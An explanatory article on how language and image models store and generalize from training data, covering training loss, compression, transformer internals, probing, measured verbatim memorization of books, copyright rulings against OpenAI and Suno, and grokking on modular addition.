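# How generative models represent their training data, and why their errors differ from human misunderstandings

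## How generative models learn, and how researchers look inside them

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound resembling the examples in its training data. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude write text, and image generators turn written descriptions into pictures. Both are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers design a training procedure that sets these numbers automatically, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out what it has learned.

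One view is that a trained model is a compressed store of its training data, and that whatever it produces is a degraded copy of something that went in, as in the well-known comparison of ChatGPT to a "blurry JPEG" of the web. A rival view is that a model is a set of learned rules from which it computes answers, including answers to questions that nobody has asked before. If models produce degraded copies, their mistakes should occur mostly where the original material was rare, whereas a faulty rule should produce the same kind of mistake repeatedly, even on common material. A real model could be some of each, and both views can be tested against the evidence on what models copy, what they compute and where they fail.

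### Training by prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are usually words or parts of words. Given a run of tokens, it returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Training takes real text, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, and turns it into a penalty, −log p. The loss on a text of n tokens is the average penalty:

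loss = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Take the sentence "The cat drank milk", treat each word as one token, and invent some probabilities:

| Next token | Probability, given the words before it | Penalty (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| cat | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| drank | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| milk | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The penalties add up to 16 bits, so the loss is 4 bits per token. (Developers usually take natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) The penalty would be zero for a token the model had given a probability of 1 and 10 bits for one it had given 1/1024, so confident mistakes get large penalties.

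The training procedure then calculates, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. After such a step, the probability of "milk" might rise from 1/4 to 1/2, which brings the average down to 3.75 bits. Since the probabilities must sum to one, those of "water" and "wine" fall a little. The procedure repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody enters the fact that cats are animals or that people and animals drink liquids. Such regularities get into the parameters only to the extent that they reduce the loss. The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence in the data shifts the probabilities towards itself exactly as a true one does.

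The idea of a model as a store is related to an exact mathematical result about compression. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how arithmetic coding turns any model that predicts the next symbol into a lossless compressor. A token with probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits, so the example sentence would need roughly 16 bits, compared with 144 for its 18 characters at eight bits each. Minimizing the training loss is therefore the same as minimizing the length of the compressed text.

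The equivalence is about using a model to compress a text that someone supplies, and the recipient needs both the 16 bits and an identical copy of the model to recover the sentence. This does not imply that the parameters contain the sentence. The experiments of Delétang and colleagues also fit poorly with the idea that a model simply stores its training data. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Stored web pages would be little help in predicting grey pixels, so the model probably picks up regularities from the part of the file it has already processed. Not every network can do this. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed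 Wikipedia text to 17% of its size but more than doubled the size of the image data.

These figures also exclude the size of the model. The seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but with the parameters included at two bytes each, the total is about fourteen times the size of the original file. Compression figures also don't establish whether a model retains particular passages, which requires direct tests of its output.

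### What the networks compute

Nearly all prominent language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer first looks up each token of the input in a table that holds an embedding for every token in the vocabulary. The embedding gives each position in the text a vector, which is a list of typically thousands of numbers.

The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write each layer as an addition:

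new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector at any point (called the "residual stream") equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Every component takes its input from this running total and adds its output to it.

Attention moves information between positions. Suppose the model is computing what comes after "The cat drank". At the position of "drank", an attention unit, or head, multiplies the running vector by a matrix of parameters to get a "query". It uses two more matrices to compute a "key" and a "value" for this position and each earlier one. The head then gives each position a weight, which is larger the better the key there matches the query. The weights sum to one, so if "cat" gets a weight of 0.7, 70% of what the head adds at "drank" comes from the value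 at "cat". A layer has many heads working in parallel, each with its own matrices.

The feed-forward part handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to make it much longer, applies a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer set negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original length. Barez and colleagues draw a rough distinction between attention, which moves information between positions, and feed-forward layers, which transform it and often retrieve facts. After the final layer, one more matrix converts the last position's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate sampling rule picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, depending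 on the sampling rule and chance.

Researchers have worked out some of what these parts do together in small networks. In the sequence A B C A B, for example, the natural continuation is C. In a two-layer transformer without feed-forward parts, one head copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at C includes information about the B before it. A head in the next layer, working at the second B, uses that information to attend to C and raises the probability of C. Researchers call this an induction circuit. It is a fair example of a learned rule because it works on any repeated tokens, whether or not the training data contained that sequence. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

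Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn instead to estimate the noise that has been added to a picture. Each training step mixes a random amount of random noise into a picture and adjusts the network's parameters to bring its estimate closer to the noise that was added. When there is little noise, the network only has to clean up texture, but heavy noise leaves hardly any of the picture, so a good estimate has to draw on what pictures with the same caption generally look like. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise the network estimates, until an image is left. The network also receives the user's description as input at each step.

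### Parameters and activations

Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. They store what the model learned and stay fixed while people use it. Activations, such as the running vectors just described, are temporary numbers that the network computes from each input, and they hold the information specific to that input.

If a user writes "My sister's name is Ilse" and asks for the name a few lines later, the model can answer correctly without any change to its parameters, because the name is in the input and the activations carry it. The answer to "What is the capital of France?" has to come from the parameters unless the input contains it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, adds external storage as a third place where information can be held. A chat product may save the sister's name in a database and insert it into the input of a later conversation,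 which looks like learning to the user. The distinction also matters for diagnosing errors, since a wrong date may come from the parameters or from a document in the input that contains the error.

Lin describes the information in a model's parameters as a lossy and biased compression of the training data, but argues that it is not a lookup table, because most outputs recombine patterns from many sources. This is a reasonable middle position, though Lin's argument is conceptual and includes no measurement of how much models copy.

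Models are first trained to predict text from large collections. Developers then train them on examples of instructions with good responses, and usually after that on human judgements of which responses are better, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lin stresses that both later stages change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter that could be removed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose parameters are public, shows the difference. Its official app had filters outside the model that interrupted answers on politically sensitive topics, but the parameters also produced refusals, and outside groups had to retrain or edit the parameters to remove them.

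R1 is also a reasoning model, a language model that its developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In a common form of this training, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training then makes the attempts that reached a correct answer more probable. The model still generates one token at a time, but each token goes back into the input, so later computation can use intermediate results, and a longer chain of steps lets the model use more computation on a problem.

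### Probes and interventions

Researchers with full access to a model can look up every parameter and record every activation, but they don't know what the numbers mean. They have two main ways to find out.

One way to look inside a network is to use a probe, a small model that learns to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A researcher might run ten thousand sentences through a language model, save the activation vectors from layer 12, label each word as a noun, verb and so on, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the vectors. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the vectors contain information about parts of speech that a simple classifier can recover.

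Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. An accuracy of 87.8%, for example, needs a comparison, because probes can recover a good deal even from networks with random parameters. A probe may also memorize the labels. To control for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) trained the same kind of probe on words with random labels and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. Simple linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, tended to be clearly more accurate on the real task than on the random labels. More complex probes often were not, which suggests that some of their accuracy came from the probes' own memorization.

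A larger problem, even with a well-controlled probe, is that the network's later layers may never use the information the probe reads. Researchers train the probe separately from the network, so it can pick up information that is left over from an earlier stage of the computation or that accompanies something the network does use.

To test whether a property found by a linear probe affects the model's output, researchers intervene by changing the activations or parameters. One method erases what the probe found. If w is the direction in which the probe reads the property, the researcher replaces the activation vector h with h − (h·w / w·w) w, which removes the part of h that lies along w, and lets the computation continue. Another method, activation patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the second run's output moves towards the first's.

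Studies with such methods have had mixed results on whether models use the properties that probes detect. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers used a probe for singular and plural subjects to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree. In another experiment, from 2021, researchers erased properties such as parts of speech and found that removing an easily detected property did not reliably make the model's predictions worse.

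Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer network to count black shapes in simple images until it made no errors. The network divides each image into patches and reads the answer from one extra position. In the final layers, probes could recover the total count from the patches that contained shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying a single shape's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image that had the same shape in the same place changed the answer from 1 to 2. A probe can therefore recover information that doesn't affect the answer, and recover little from activations that do. The network was an image classifier trained on a toy task, so the result shows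 that this mismatch can happen, but not how often it does.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports something similar in language models. It takes a probe that separates true from false statements and splits the probe's direction into features, the separate properties that a network encodes. The features that best matched this direction were often not the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Choosing features by how active they were as well as how closely they matched changed the behaviour nearly three times as often as choosing them by match alone.

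The results of interventions also need careful interpretation. If nothing changes after an erasure, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere or reach the same output in another way. If something does change, the erasure may have damaged a neighbouring property. Even a mechanism that passes the test seldom explains all of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that the circuits researchers identify typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour being studied.

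## How much of its training data a model keeps word for word

Researchers can measure how much of its training data a model holds without knowing what any single parameter does. Some estimate how much information fits into the parameters, and others check whether models reproduce particular texts.

### How much fits into the parameters

A model that correctly completes "17 + 25 =" may have seen that sum in training, or it may have learned to add. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by bringing in a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the kind of data in question. They count as "unintended memorization" only what the trained model knows about a text x beyond what the reference model supplies:

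unintended memorization of x = H(x | reference model) − H(x | reference model and trained model)

Here H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x, for a reader who already has the models named after the bar. No program can compute this length in general, so Morris and colleagues estimate it from probabilities, as in arithmetic coding. They estimate the first term as −log₂ of the probability that the reference model gives to x. They estimate the second term the same way, using whichever of the two models gives x the higher probability. If a 50-token passage takes 150 bits under the reference model and 20 bits under the trained one, the trained model has memorized 130 bits of it. If the trained model predicts the passage no better than the reference model does, the score is zero, even if the trained model can complete the passage perfectly.

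To find a model's capacity, the largest amount it can memorize, the team trained small transformers on random data, which has no patterns to generalize from. Each sequence had 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. If a trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the difference must be information it has memorized about that sequence. Models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters memorized small datasets completely. On larger datasets, the total memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences.

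The parameters in these runs were 16-bit numbers, so most of their bits were not used for this kind of storage. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 at 16 bits, and training doesn't always find the best parameter values, so the capacity estimate is rough and strictly a lower bound.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated web text, where a model can also save bits by learning general patterns. When the dataset fit within their capacity, the models mostly memorized it. Once it outgrew that capacity, they memorized less of individual passages and began to predict unseen text better. Morris and colleagues link this change to grokking, a network's delayed shift from memorized answers to a general rule. One possible explanation is that a model with no room to store passages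 separately has to use the same parameters for what they have in common. On the largest datasets, models completed passages from their training data almost exactly as often as passages they had never seen, so generalization could account for all the verbatim matches.

These results allow a rough estimate for a full-sized model. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. If the same ratio holds for it, which is an extrapolation from models hundreds of times smaller, then:

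8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

Suppose that storing ordinary prose takes 3 bits per token on top of a general knowledge of the language. The model then has room for 9.6 billion tokens, which is less than a thousandth of its training data but would still be 96,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. (It is safer to count tokens than bytes here. The paper puts the corpus at around 7 terabytes, which would be less than half a byte per token and looks too small.)

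A real model must hold fewer books than that, because grammar, facts and everything else it learns use some of the same capacity. Training also repeated the random sequences far more often, about 500 times each even in a dataset of four million, whereas developers typically use most documents once or a few times. A model therefore can't store all of its training data, but it could still store a good deal of text.

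### Copies of particular books

The standard test for copies gives a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether the most probable continuation matches the original exactly. Getting a model to reproduce training text this way is called extraction. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability of an exact match instead of giving a yes-or-no result. It covers 14 models with public parameters and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers, including Meta, used for training.

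Cooper and colleagues took 100 tokens starting at every tenth character of each book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the other 50 exactly. This probability is the product of the 50 token probabilities, so it can be calculated without generating any text. A model that gave every token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted passage.

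By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. That figure is an average, and the share varied enormously between books. The table shows the coverage of two novels, J. K. Rowling's *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, at two stricter thresholds.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
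|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

In most models, the results for most of the 200 books were similar to those for *Sandman Slim*. But at the original threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B covered 96.3% of *Harry Potter* and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Coverage also varied between models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for a DeepSeek model and 5.8% for one from Alibaba's Qwen series. A longer prompt also raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800. Any estimate of how much of a book a model has memorized therefore depends on the test used.

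In the most extreme case, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, supplying only chapter headings. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) have also extracted book text from deployed commercial products.

Chance and fluency in English are poor explanations for a model's ability to reproduce such 50-token passages. Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold, and in one of the books none reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely quoted passages from one of the Books3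 titles, such as verses from the King James Bible.

With shorter passages, though, a match can be misleading. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. An earlier method searched for a prompt, shorter than the target sentence, that would make a model output that sentence, and success was taken as a sign of memorization. The method worked on Llama 2 13B for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

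Their remedy is to compare training passages with similar passages that the model can't have seen. Given 999 unseen passages, a researcher can set the threshold at the tenth-highest probability among them. If the two sets of text are alike, another unseen passage will exceed that threshold at most 1% of the time. The team applied the idea to OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, using Wikipedia articles from before and after its training cutoff. When the model had to supply ten tokens, it exactly matched 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copies could be lucky predictions. When it had to supply 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

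This is partly a reply to Morris and colleagues, who argue that output alone doesn't prove memorization because people can coax a language model into producing almost any string. Cooper and colleagues agree that a match must be compared with a baseline, but they consider extraction good evidence of memorization once that is done. They add that the "unseen" text in studies that found otherwise may have contained near-copies of training text. I think the disagreement is minor, since the matched passages serve much the same purpose as a reference model.

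The larger difference is that Morris and colleagues removed every duplicate from their data, whereas quotations and copies of popular books appear all over the web.

Tests for exact matches also miss copies with trivial changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) search for a model's most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the original. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, counting these near-copies raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%, while the rate for articles from after the training cutoff stayed close to zero. For *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 70B, it added 1,606 passages, four-fifths of which had no chance of appearing in their exact form. The typical changes were small, such as a space after a dash, and may come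 from different editions of the novel in the training data.

A model can also store a passage that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues paired older books with new ones by the same writers and used the highest probability of any passage in the new book as the threshold for the old one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded its threshold. But a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear with 95% confidence, which at a thousand attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book could be extracted verbatim within 100,000 attempts. The 68.5% figure is also less certain, because each threshold rests on a single comparison book and has no known error rate. A model trained on reviews that describe a bestseller's plot might give the book's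 sentences slightly higher probabilities without having stored their wording.

### Which passages a model keeps

Repetition in the training data is strongly associated with memorization. In the book study by Cooper and colleagues, the seven largest models, from several developers, had memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that many websites quote. Repetition probably also explains much of the gap in memorization between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, but the researchers could not confirm this because they could not inspect the Llama models' full training data.

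Larger models memorize more of their training data word for word. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models from six families with known training data. They gave each model 32 tokens from a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Within a family, the share of memorized passages rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. Between families, it differed by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, which was trained only on computer code, memorized nearly 10%, while the first OLMo models memorized far less. Better models did not necessarily memorize a larger share. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set.

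Memorization also depends on the kind of text. In the researchers' sample, code and other strictly structured text made up 74.3% of what Pythia 12B had memorized, and free prose only 8.6%. Prose tended to make up a larger share of the memorized text in larger models. The tokens in memorized passages also tended to be more common, but there were many exceptions in both directions, so token frequency alone doesn't determine whether a model memorizes a passage.

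Some of these passages may hardly deserve to be called memorized. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the passages that the Pythia models could complete in the same 32-token test into three groups:

- **Recited** passages occur at least six times in the training data. Software licences and religious texts are typical.
- **Reconstructed** passages follow an obvious pattern, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", which a model could continue without having seen it.
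- **Recollected** passages are the remainder, with few copies and no such pattern.

Recited passages were the majority at every size. Recollected ones grew fastest, from 4.49% of the total in the model with 70 million parameters to 11.34% in the one with 12 billion, which suggests that large models can retain a text after only a few exposures. The number of reconstructed passages barely increased, presumably because even the smallest model could continue simple patterns. A statistical model that sorted passages this way also predicted memorization better than one that treated them all alike.

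Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?*, dispute the last group. They trained image-recognition networks to identify a passage's category from the language model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. If the categories corresponded to different mechanisms, the networks should have told them apart. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the worst category scored 64.7% under the original scheme and 89.0% under a simpler one. The simpler scheme sorts passages into those the model can "guess" because most of the continuation follows from the prompt, those it has to "recall", and those it hasn't memorized.

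Many supposedly recollected passages had attention patterns like those of one of the other groups. One example was a list of file paths in a program, which repeats with small variations but is too irregular to count as a pattern under the original rules. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorization after a few exposures may be an illusion, and they cite earlier work in which models memorized random sequences only after at least a few dozen occurrences. Prashanth and colleagues had noticed that many recollected passages were legal or religious texts, which are likely to occur often in slightly different versions.

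The objection is strong for these examples, but the classifiers are a kind of probe, so they don't show that these attention patterns cause the model to reproduce the text. They also used only attention, so they could have missed a difference in the feed-forward layers. It is still not known how often a large model keeps a passage that actually appeared only once or twice in its training data.

### The blurry JPEG

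The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail, and software fills the gaps with plausible values when it displays the picture. Chiang suggested that a language model does something similar with text, and that its false statements are compression artifacts. He also pointed out that the best way to compress a file full of sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic, so the comparison allows for a model that learns some rules.

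The capacity estimate supports the idea that models lose much of their training data. At 3 bits per token, the 15 trillion tokens in the example above would take up 45 trillion bits, over 1,500 times what the model could hold. It can keep very little of most documents beyond what they share with many others. But JPEG compression at a given setting treats a whole picture in much the same way, whereas Llama 3.1 70B holds *Harry Potter* almost letter for letter and next to nothing of *Sandman Slim*. A closer comparison would be an image with a few perfectly sharp patches and most of the rest repainted from general knowledge of what such scenes look like.

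In the compression experiments of Delétang and colleagues, Chinchilla's success with photographs and speech can't have come from a blurred copy of those files. The compression was also lossless, but only because the compressed file supplies the bits that the model fails to predict. A chatbot writes its answers without those bits, so it produces plausible text that need not be a version of any particular original. Chiang's comparison therefore illustrates well how models lose detail and fill gaps plausibly, but it gives a poor idea of how unevenly they store text and what they can do with material they have never stored.

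### What the courts have decided

Courts have had to decide whether a model's parameters contain copies in the legal sense. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court in Munich largely sided with GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, against OpenAI. The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that both sides agreed OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and that simple questions got ChatGPT to reproduce large parts of them. OpenAI argued that its models reflect statistical patterns in the whole dataset and store no specific texts, and that users are responsible for what they prompt.

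The court held that a text can be fixed in numerical probability values, and that this is a form of copying. GEMA did not have to show where in the parameters the lyrics were. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the judges also rejected OpenAI's defence under the European exception for text and data mining, because the exception covers temporary analysis and not lasting copies inside a model. They held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the output.

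OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the ruling misunderstands the technology, since models don't store copies of their training data that anyone can simply call up. This fairly describes how models treat most of their training data, but it doesn't fit the results for *Harry Potter*. One would also expect a model to memorize well-known lyrics, because they are short and appear on many websites.

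The same Munich court went further in 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, whose model generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works with some loss, and counted memorization in the model as an infringement in its own right. Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright* quotes Suno as saying that the ruling mischaracterizes its technology and that the company is considering an appeal.

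In London, the picture agency Getty Images had less success against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Part of its case failed because the acts had taken place outside the United Kingdom. The Freelance says the Munich court's view that a model contains copies directly contradicts the London ruling. The rulings may conflict partly because a model is more likely to memorize a few famous songs than most photographs in a large archive.

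The measurements on books suggest that neither answer will hold for every model and every work. Cooper and colleagues, who include legal scholars, argue that Llama 3.1 70B may legally be a derivative work of *Harry Potter* but not of most other books they tested. For the same reason, they consider class actions, in which one case covers thousands of authors, a poor way to decide claims about memorization.

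## How training produces general rules and new images

A large language model has to generalize partly because its parameters can store only a small part of its training data. But limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because many networks with enough parameters to memorize every training example still do well on new ones.

### Learning labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that such networks can memorize even random labels. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one, so a photograph of a cat might be labeled "ship". A network with about 1.65 million parameters learned the assigned label of every training picture. On new pictures it was right 9.78% of the time, about the same as guessing. When they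 trained the same network in the same way on the real labels, it was right on 85.75% of new pictures.

A larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Networks could even learn labels for pictures of pure noise.

This was a puzzle for the usual statistical view of learning. A curve with enough bends can pass through any set of points, so a perfect fit gives no information about where the next point will lie. By the same reasoning, a network that can fit any labels should be unreliable on new pictures. Developers often restrict networks to prevent this, for example with weight decay, which pulls all parameters slightly towards zero during training. But weight decay and random cropping of the training pictures together raised accuracy on new pictures only from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of the ability to generalize came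 from something else. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) states that the set of functions these networks can learn isn't simple, yet the ones training finds generalize well.

The network and the training procedure were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from how the procedure interacts with the data. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, a blog post reviewing later research, describes one likely explanation. A change to the parameters that helps to detect wings lowers the loss on thousands of pictures of birds and aeroplanes, so many training steps push the parameters in the same direction. A change that stores the label of one odd picture lowers the loss on that picture only. The network therefore tends to learn shared structure first. Random labels have no shared structure, so the network has to store them individually, which is slower.

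A network can also memorize examples and learn general rules at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomized some of the labels, the network learned every training label, including the wrong ones, but its error rate on new pictures rose gradually with the share of random labels. Researchers use the term "benign overfitting" for harmless cases, where a memorized exception affects only predictions for very similar inputs. Memorizing exceptions may even help a model keep a general rule. If a model stores the fact that penguins don't fly as a special case, it doesn't have to weaken what it has learned about birds in general.

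### A network that learned to add

It is hard to say exactly what rule a network has learned for recognizing birds. Researchers have had more success with modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock, because 8 + 7 = 15, and dividing 15 by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

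Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training sums right and nearly all the others wrong, as a memorized table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this delayed improvement, called grokking, in 2022.

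Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was computing. It treats each number as an angle, as a clock does, and adds by rotation. The embedding turns a number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w sets how far one unit turns the hand. The attention and feed-forward parts combine the values for the two numbers:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

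The last part of the network gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which it can calculate from the two values above. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct remainder gets the highest score.

On a 12-hour clock, w is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The formulas give:

cos = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0

sin = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

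The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is three o'clock. However, the score for 3 is 1, while its neighbours 2 and 4 get 0.87, so a little noise could produce the wrong answer. A second hand that turns 150° per unit fixes this:

| Possible answer | Score at 30° per unit | Score at 150° per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
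| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The gap between the right answer and the best wrong one grows from 0.13 to 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five such speeds. Once the network has the right angle for a number, that angle works in every sum containing that number, including sums missing from the training data.

The team tested this account by intervening on the network as well as by looking for patterns in its activations. Removing any one of the five speeds from the output raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Accuracy did not change when the team replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units in the feed-forward layer with values from simple trigonometric formulas.

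Because the researchers knew the rule, they could look for it during training. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorized. The rotation mechanism then grew gradually until about pass 9,400, but accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed because the memorized answers still interfered. Over the next few thousand passes, the network lost the memorized answers and its accuracy on unseen sums jumped. Weight decay probably drives this loss, since the rotation mechanism gets the same training sums right with smaller parameters than the memorized table needs. Without weight decay or a similar restriction, these networks never generalized. The photograph classifiers of Zhang and colleagues did well without such a restriction, so it matters much more in some tasks than in others.

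Training can find solutions other than rotation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings have led to different mechanisms for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of rotation speeds to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the parameters' random starting values give some solutions a head start. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models use many more mechanisms for harder tasks, so a language model might not do ordinary addition by rotation.

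### When the rule comes before memorization

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that whether a network memorizes or generalizes first depends on its size, so the memorization-first order seen in grokking is not universal. They trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division and measured how many passes through the training data each needed to get 99% of unseen problems right. They also measured how many passes the same model needed to memorize random answers to an equally large set of problems.

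The smallest models learned neither the training problems nor the rule. Somewhat larger models could learn the rule faster than they could memorize random answers, and they did well on unseen problems with no delay. Even larger models could memorize faster than they could learn the rule, so they memorized the training problems first and generalized later.

The main reason is that large models memorize quickly. Song and Ye found that memorization time depends mostly on f, the share of the model's capacity that the random answers would fill:

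passes needed to memorize ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f)

By this formula, a model needs about 37 passes through the data to memorize the answers if they fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 if they fill half. Larger models also learn the rule faster, but the time to learn it falls less steeply with size than the time to memorize the answers, so at some model size the two times are equal.

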